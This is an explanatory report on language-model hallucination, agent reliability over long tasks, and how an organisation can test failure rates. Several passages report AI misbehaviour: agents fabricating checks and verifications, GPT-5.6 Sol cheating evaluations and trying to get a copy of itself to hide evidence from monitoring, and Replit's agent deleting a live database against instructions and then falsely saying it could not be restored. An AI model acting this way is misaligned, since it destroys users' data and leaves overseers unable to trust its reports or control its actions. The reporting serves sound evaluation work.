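Test scores influence a model indirectly, because developers use them to choose among training data, methods and finished versions. Training can also encourage guessing directly. When developers reward only correct results, as they do for mathematics and program code, a model gets no more reward for abstaining than for answering wrongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that added a reward for "I don't know" to this kind of training. Moderate rewards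 significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, and changing the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and errors.

It is harder to say how much of the problem grading explains. Kalai and colleagues show that a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to teach a model to abstain. But developers also care about complaints, lawsuits and reputation, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues have not measured how the pressure from grading compares with these opposing pressures.

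### What human feedback does to hedged answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements instead of known correct answers. Raters compare two outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer complete, specific answers to ones that express doubt, the model will learn to produce complete, specific answers whether or not they are well founded.

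This can happen even when raters care about the truth, because they can act only on the errors they notice. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, and a rater chooses between its specific answer and "I don't know". The rater picks the specific answer unless they spot a mistake in it, and they spot one mistake in four. Out of 100 comparisons, the rater picks the specific answer all 60 times it is right and 30 of the 40 times it is wrong, so the reward model is trained on data that makes the answer look 90% reliable.

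If the rater caught every mistake, the specific answer would win only when it was right. Guessing would then be the better strategy only when the model was more than 50% confident, as it is with a penalty of one point. If the rater caught fewer than half of the mistakes, a specific answer would win most comparisons even if it were always wrong. A carefully formatted answer with dates and references looks as if it took more work than a hedged one, and a rater may not have time to check the references. The same training may also make errors more convincing.

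That calculation shows how the effect could arise, but the evidence for its size is less direct. One of the ten tests, WildBench, grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts. The graders are language models, but the people who wrote the instructions put helpfulness first.

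Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options closely matched its success rate, according to OpenAI's own measurements. Afterwards, the match was worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on this research, Vempala attributes the decline to post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The GPT-4 comparison covers only one model and cannot separate the effect of human preferences from that of other rewards.

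Human feedback also removes errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output. Many raters would recognise these errors, but they would be unlikely to recognise a wrong date for a planning decision. Feedback should therefore help least with the obscure facts on which a base model is weakest.

### Covering a language without ever being wrong

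Another branch of theory studies whether a generator can produce every valid output and no invalid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model this as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An algorithm and an adversary both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must output one that has not yet been revealed. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs belongs to the chosen language.

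The algorithm never sees an invalid string and never learns whether its own output was valid. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that under these conditions, for most interesting lists of languages, an algorithm cannot work out which one the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to generate valid strings for every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

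Their method avoids errors by generating from an increasingly narrow set of strings. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises it, the algorithm considers languages that contain every string shown so far and orders them so that each is contained in the one before. It then outputs a string from the innermost language it has reached. After enough examples, the true language stays in this chain, and the innermost language is either the true language or a subset of it, so the output is valid. But that subset may be very small, and the algorithm cannot determine when its outputs have become reliably valid.

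*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether a better method could avoid this loss. It draws the examples at random from the language and defines two requirements. A generator is consistent if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it can output anything invalid or repeat an example goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string it has not yet seen goes to one. The paper proves that whenever a list is too hard for identification in Gold's sense, no generator from a large class can meet both requirements. The class includes every system that produces text one piece at a time, as language models do.

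An example adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows where the conflict comes from. The strings are whole numbers, positive and negative. One candidate language contains all of them, and the others each contain every number from some starting point upwards: 0, −1, −2 and so on. Suppose the smallest number shown so far is −7.

If the adversary keeps showing only numbers from −7 upwards, the generator must eventually stop producing anything below −7, or it will produce invalid numbers in the case where the true language starts at −7. Once it has stopped, the adversary shows −8 and repeats the process. If the adversary does this forever, it shows every number, so the true language contains all the numbers, and the generator has repeatedly stopped producing some of them. A generator that didn't stop would have produced invalid numbers in one of the other cases.

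Later work has removed some of the restrictions. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju found a list for which no generator can have breadth without errors, and that both teams then extended the result to a broad family of lists. A generator whose range of output eventually stops changing still fails even if it is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei, however, found a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

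These theorems describe what is possible in the long run and don't give an error rate for an actual model. A generator counts as inconsistent if it could ever output a single invalid string, even with a probability of one in a billion, which is too small a risk to matter to a council. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) comes closer to practice by allowing a certain rate of errors. It proves that for every rate, some list of languages permits generation at that rate but no lower, and that this still holds when the generator must also cover a given share of the language. The question most important to a designer, when a higher error rate would let a generator cover more of the language, remains open.

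Post-training also gives real models help that the game doesn't allow, because marking some outputs as bad amounts to showing the generator invalid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve breadth and consistency together for every countable list. They take this as an argument for human feedback. But their proof requires correct labels, and the rater who catches one mistake in four gives wrong labels to the rest.

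The theorems do explain why the problem is worse for a system that has to handle everything. The conflict arises because the generator must be able to produce every valid string, including those the examples barely support. A system that only has to produce some valid strings can keep to those the examples support well.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar input

A narrow classifier that sorts a council's letters into five departments cannot invent a sixth, but it can still be confidently wrong. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into percentages that add up to 100, even when the letter belongs to none of the departments. If somebody sends the council a wedding invitation by mistake, Parks might get 95% because the invitation mentions a garden. That figure measures how much better Parks fits than the other four departments, not whether the letter resembles anything in the training data.

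Classifiers also make errors on facts they cannot learn from their data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, compares labelling photographs of pets as "cat" or "dog" with labelling them by the pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn the first task from millions of examples. It would always make errors on the second, no matter how advanced it was, because a photograph does not show when the pet was born.

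The developers of a narrow system would normally notice if a task was hopeless, because an error rate near 100% in testing would end the project. A general-purpose system attempts the same kind of task without having been tested on it, and it has many more possible wrong answers. A classifier that sends letters to one of five departments at random is right one time in five, and a clerk in the wrong department can send the letter back. A random guess at a day of the year is right one time in 365, and the user sees only a plausible date, with no sign that it is wrong.

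Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a simple example of an unfamiliar prompt. Two possible languages contain the same strings beginning with "a", but strings beginning with "b" must have odd lengths in one language and even lengths in the other. A model has seen a million strings, all beginning with "a", and a user types "b" and asks for a continuation. The million examples provide no evidence about whether the length should be odd or even, and a million more strings beginning with "a" would not help. To the user, the continuation will look just like the answers for which the model had ample evidence.

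BoneView showed the same weakness with infants below its minimum age, but its maker could state the age range. The training text of a general-purpose model has no comparable boundary that a clerk could check before typing a question.

### What a model loses by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication is avoidable. They point out that a system built from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator would never fabricate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. A model also doesn't need to be very capable to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

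The objection is correct, because the theorems do not rule out a model that abstains. They show only that a model cannot closely imitate its training text, or cover everything valid, without sometimes being wrong. The database with a calculator avoids fabrication by answering only a fixed set of questions, which makes it a narrow system. A general-purpose model that abstains often enough to be safe loses some of the coverage people chose it for.

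How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it can tell them from its errors. If it could do this perfectly, it would withhold only the errors. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple, imperfect method. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

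| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones per hundred questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 53% to 75%. But it left 44% of the questions unanswered, and because it gave fewer correct answers, the version with the check would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

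The remaining errors are more troubling for a reviewer because the model gave much the same wrong answer twice, so a method that looks for inconsistent answers cannot find them. SimpleQA consists of difficult trivia, so these rates would be lower on everyday questions, but repeated errors of this kind can occur in any subject.

The researchers also put the scoring rule into the question. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, which suggests that a user can influence the balance with an instruction. But they still did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

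Search reduces the number of facts a model lacks, but when a search finds nothing useful, the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining. Longer answers complicate this choice. A two-page biography may contain 40 claims, of which the model has good grounds for 37, and it should leave out the other three or mark them as doubtful. The theory barely covers this case because it classifies a whole answer as valid, wrong or an abstention.

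The right threshold depends on the job. Suppose a council clerk needs 5 minutes to answer a routine question when the system abstains, and 20 minutes to put things right when it gives a resident a wrong answer. Having the system answer saves time on average only if the chance of error is below a quarter, which is the 75% threshold again. If a wrong answer about a deadline could make a tenant lose their home, the threshold would have to be so high that clerks would answer most of those questions themselves.

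## Which errors to expect, in single answers and in long tasks

Language models make many of their errors on easy cases, so a clerk who cannot check every answer will miss many of them by checking only the hard cases. In long tasks, a mistake near the start can ruin hours of later work.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tests whether users can predict where a model will fail. The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from an open scientific project. Some were only pre-trained, while developers had trained the rest further to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback. Nine models came in both versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of size from that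 of the extra training.

They used five sets of questions:

- Addition: 3,142 sums with numbers of up to 100 digits.
- Anagrams: 1,570 scrambled English words of 3 to 20 letters.
- Geography: 2,341 questions asking for the largest city within a given distance of another place.
- Science: about 1,500 multiple-choice questions, from basic facts to graduate-level problems.
- Transformations: 730 office-like jobs, such as putting a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order.

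The researchers gave every model each question in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and websites. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

To measure difficulty, the researchers asked people how likely the average person was to get sample questions wrong. They then used features such as the number of carried digits in a sum to place the questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The anagram "efe" scored 18, and "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

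The models made more errors on questions that people consider hard, but the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which errors were rare. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. In most of the other question sets, a council that used these models "only for the easy ones" would have had no range of difficulty in which it could rely on them.

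Zhou and colleagues suspect that this reflects developers' goals. Answering a hard question correctly raises a benchmark score as much as answering an easy one, and training data has come to include more difficult material.

Wrong answers also replaced avoidance. The researchers measured this with the ratio i/(a + i), the share of a model's failures that are incorrect answers (i) rather than avoidant ones (a). Suppose an early model gets 20 questions in 100 right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong. Its ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. If a later version gets 60 right, avoids 4 and gets 36 wrong, its ratio is 36/40, or 0.9. The later version is three times as accurate, but its users receive nearly twice as many wrong answers.

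In the study, the ratio rose with model size, and the extra training reduced avoidance much further. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. The models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, whereas a cautious person would.

Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could have read as an answer, rather than a sign of caution. This was useless but fairly harmless, because a user would notice it at once. Models with the extra training said more often that they did not know, but not often enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance.

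Wording also affected whether the models answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". The extra training made the models much less sensitive to wording on average, but some questions at every level of difficulty still got different results when phrased differently. Some phrasings reduced errors on hard questions and increased them on easy ones. A clerk who adjusts a prompt until it handles the ten hardest letters may therefore make it worse at the other 990.

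### What people accepted as correct

The researchers also tested whether people could make up for these errors. They recruited participants online, showed them answers from the models and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants could also say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to accept a wrong answer as correct.

Participants made this mistake rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with the scrambled ones, even if they couldn't have found the word themselves. In contrast, checking an answer to which city within 98 km of Altea has the most people takes about as much knowledge as answering the question.

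People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is hazardous where the truth is critical. Their evidence supports this for members of the public judging answers in subjects they may know little about. An experienced housing officer reading a summary of a housing file has much more relevant knowledge, so experiments on professional reviewers are a better guide to which errors the officer would catch.

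### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected outside researchers' reactions to the study. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, objected that the models tested dated from 2023. By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason in steps, and Haya saw a marked improvement when he tried some of the study's questions on it. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and society, considered sums, anagrams and geography especially hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for these tasks. Josep Curto, who teaches data science, pointed out that the participants were not experts, which the study's researchers had acknowledged.

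The objection that the tasks are unsuitable is fair for anagrams, since a model receives text in chunks rather than letters. It doesn't apply to the transformations, which resemble ordinary office work. Both GPT and LLaMA models failed at easy transformations.

In reply to the objection about old models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published examples from four newer ones. The reasoning model o1-preview solved an anagram of "electroluminescence" but unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The researchers picked these examples to make their point, so the examples are evidence that such errors still occurred, but not of how often.

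Later figures make the finding about avoidance look less general. The same ratio, calculated from Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for models from 2025, is 0.97 for o4-mini but only 0.25 for GPT-5-mini. Among the larger models, without the self-check, it is 0.97 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5. Wrong answers replaced avoidance in the GPT models up to 2023, but developers can evidently reverse the change.

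The ratio can also mislead a buyer. Gemini 3 Pro left almost no question unanswered, yet it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.5 because it got many more right. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a ratio of 1, the worst possible.

The finding about difficulty has held up better. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports running GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length, METR's measure of difficulty, was a poor predictor of which tasks fell into which group.

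The type of work may be a better guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users. Neither of the last two rates could have been guessed from the other, though we might expect a person who can write such code to be able to start a training run.

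### Omissions, inventions and work not done

An answer can be wrong because of what it leaves out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) composed 64 short radiology descriptions from templates. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked only for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models completed the work-up itself in 91% of cases.

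More capable models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule, but only nine cases were usable because many of its replies were empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83%, even when told to mention only the nodule.

Models that leave out a serious finding can be defended as following instructions when the instruction forbids mentioning anything else, but a doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule has not asked for a collapsed lung to be left out. People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into it.

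The descriptions were artificial and language models judged the answers, so the exact percentages may not hold in a hospital. The comparison is still informative because each model had been able to report the same finding in the same text. Answer length seems to matter. Answers to a single narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger, while answers to an open request averaged 1,770 characters. With three questions about the nodule and longer answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the danger 88% of the time, but the two OpenAI models still never did.

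A general-purpose system asked only to name a department could likewise overlook the last line of the tenant's letter about the boiler.

A broad request can produce the opposite error, where a model reports something that isn't there. Shin also gave models chest images and asked them to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none, though there were only 11 such images. When the task was to count ribs, no model reported an object that wasn't there.

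A reader can look up an invented source, such as the paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that Westlaw's tool quoted, but can't look up an invented observation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 25 of them (26%), the error that led to the failure began with a fabrication, meaning that an agent reported a fact it had not observed, a search result it had not obtained or a check it had not made.

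Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of the actual key, and the tool then reported success. In one run, an agent assigned to check the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Fabrications started 39% of one system's failures and 7% of another's. The two systems' runs were of different kinds, so the difference may not be due to the systems alone.

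An agent can also produce the required result without doing the work. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its work would face, and in another task extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An earlier METR review, cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

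These errors are silent, meaning the work looks finished and no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* describes the same problem at OpenAI, where agents need close supervision because assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, its chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36% after only 20 steps. An error rate that is excellent for routing letters can therefore be poor for a job in which every step depends on the ones before.

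This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a single error ruins the task. The second is often too pessimistic. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five. Only 0.2% of steps then leave a lasting error, as if it had made one-fifth as many errors and repaired none. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.998^100, or 82%.

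A task also has no fixed number of steps, since an agent may take 20 on one attempt and 80 on the next. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. The agent usually finishes faster than the human expert would.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to extend this figure to other success rates. In his model, the agent faces a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

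success rate = 0.5^(t/H)

If the model is right, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours (t/H = 0.322), and 99% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes (t/H = 0.0145). A manager who hears that the agent can handle ten-hour tasks may wrongly expect nearly a full day of dependable work.

### Testing the model against measured horizons

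METR also publishes 80% horizons, so part of this prediction can be checked. The table uses values from METR's data file as Metavert recorded them in October 2026. Each predicted figure comes from applying the constant-hazard formula to the 50% horizon in the same row.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
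| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The constant-hazard model implies that an AI model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR estimates it at between a tenth and a quarter for every AI model. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so a buyer who needs an 80% success rate would gain little from its longer 50% horizon.

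The evidence against the model is weaker than six misses out of six suggest. METR's margins of error are wide enough to include the predicted figure for four of the AI systems, and all the estimates come from the same tasks and the same curve-fitting method.

Hamilton (2026) doubted the constant hazard for another reason, which is that a two-day task differs in kind from a two-hour one. He fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra number, k, that lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

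success rate = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, the agent's risk of failing falls the longer it has run without failing. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of k as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans.

With k at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the agent does better on very long tasks than the simple model predicts, succeeding at 35% of 20-hour tasks instead of 25%. It does worse on short tasks, so its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to 1.5, and its 99% horizon from 9 minutes to about half a minute. Ord has accepted the correction and now thinks the 99% horizon is probably shorter than his model implied.

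The half-minute estimate is unreliable, however, because it extends a curve far beyond the data behind it. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. A council that needs 99% reliability has to test the agent on the council's own short jobs.

The hazard can fall over the course of a task even if agents never recover from their errors. Suppose half of a set of tasks contain an obstacle in the first hour that the agent cannot pass, and the other half contain none. The agent fails half of the tasks in the first hour and none later, without correcting any errors. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which suggests that such differences between tasks explain part of the pattern.

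Horizons are harder to measure for the newest models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The last model it added to its list of horizons dates from spring 2026, so the stronger models released since have no published horizon.

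### Long tasks in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work is messier, and agents do worse at it. According to OpenAI, agents' success rate on its researchers' tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of this improvement may come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

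These figures allow another rough check of the constant-hazard model. If the shorter tasks take about three hours and the longer ones six, a success rate of 46% on the shorter ones implies 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, on the longer ones. The agents achieved 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, and the agents achieved 13%. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowered the success rate less than the model predicts.

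On short tasks, agents do worse than the constant-hazard model predicts. Starting from 46% success at three hours, the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from OpenAI's figures that its agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes. He argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work.

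Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's human experts start with little knowledge of the project, so a job that takes them two hours might take a regular employee much less. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, but he finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the horizons implied by benchmark scores and the lengths of real tasks at the two companies. Even a 15-minute job can fail one time in five when the instructions assume knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

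### Where errors enter a long task

The averages do not show when in a task an agent goes wrong. Wang and colleagues studied this in their 95 failed runs, most of which involved answering questions using web searches, files and code. In each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure.

Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a bad decision an agent made despite having adequate information, often in the plan. Fabrications came next at 26%, and in 11% an agent misread or ignored something it had received. Later steps could be reasonable given that first error, so a person who joined halfway through might have noticed nothing wrong.

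In 68 of the 95 runs, some message or observation contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 41 of those, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan. None of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the agents repeated the same loop with slight variations.

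Agents sometimes correct their own errors, even in runs that fail. In most of the 11 cases where human labellers had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, the agent had repaired that earlier error and then failed because of a different one. The researchers studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run in which an agent fixed its error and succeeded.

The annotator was a language model, Claude, and no person has checked its labels systematically. In 59% of the runs that could be compared, Claude placed the error within one step of where human labellers placed it. Some of the disagreement arose because Claude and the labellers were answering slightly different questions, but the exact percentages should still be read with caution.

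Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule was at fault, so restarting from just before the error would probably have led to it again. The annotator judged that a human reviewer could have caught the error in about a third of the runs, but nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer to test this.

Some failures happened without any agent making a mistake. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A user would have had no reason to treat it differently from any other answer.

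### Actions with lasting effects

None of the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed changed a system that other people share. To illustrate what can happen when a run does, they describe one from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, then download the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code downloaded and the account still under the wrong name. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the name back.

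In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 business executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it himself.

The harm came from the agent's access, and its false report could have made the harm permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This change keeps mistaken commands away from the data that customers depend on, but does not make the agent less likely to issue them.

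Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, because an agent can fail to follow them. OpenAI told METR that during its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model had tried to get around restrictions, and in some incidents had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, but warned that a later model with fewer visible incidents might just be better at avoiding detection.

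## Measuring how often a system fails at the job

Published success rates come from other organisations' tasks, so a council that wants to know how often a system will misroute its letters has to test the system on its own letters. The test is straightforward, but it takes more cases than most buyers would guess, and every task they add to the system requires more.

### Running the test

1. Define an error and its severity. Sending a parking complaint to Housing might cost a clerk 15 minutes, while sending an eviction notice to Parks might cost a tenant their home. The council should set a limit for each before it sees any results.
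2. Draw cases from the real work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that using a system haphazardly is not random testing, because each kind of case has to appear as often as it does in real use. The sample should exclude letters that clerks used when writing the prompt, since they have already adjusted the prompt to handle them.
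3. Fix the model version, prompt and tools, and write them down. For agents, Wang and colleagues also recommend recording the budget and each attempt, so that testers can trace a change in results to a change in the system.
4. Score the outputs blind. A clerk should choose the right department before seeing the system's answer, which might otherwise sway them. In a comparison of two systems, the clerk shouldn't know which output came from which.
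5. Repeat the runs, since the same letter may get a different answer the second time.
6. Test again after every change to the model, prompt or tools. If clerks have rewritten the prompt to fix failures in the last test, they need fresh letters.

A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If one letter in 200 mentions a danger to someone's life, a sample of 300 will include one or two. The council would have to search its archive for more of these letters, test the system on them and report that result separately.

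### How many cases are enough

Suppose the system routes 300 letters without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails on 1% of letters has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99^300 = 0.049). In general, if the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, known as the 95% upper bound:

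(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. A test of 300 cases with no failures therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and 3,000 cases with no failures support a claim that it is under 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 299 and about 2,995. It reviews eight sets of prompts for testing whether models produce harmful output, and the largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to support the 0.1% claim.

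The test cases must be independent. If 200 of the 300 letters are copies of one campaign group's template, the council has effectively tested about 101 letters.

Each failure raises the number of cases required. With one failure in n cases, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the council would need roughly 475 letters to claim a rate under 1%. With two failures, it would need about 630. The council should also choose the number of letters in advance, because a tester who keeps adding letters until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

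A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds of failure it checked for. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into a formal language for engineering designs. After automatic corrections, the output followed the language's rules in all 604 test cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to the mix of prompts and models tested. The claim also covers only the language's rules, and a design can follow all of them without being what the customer asked for.

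Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. A council that receives 1,000 letters a week would need 58 years of results without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a million letters. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers would need about three billion runs without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers meet such standards by combining tests with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for AI.

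### Why generality multiplies the work

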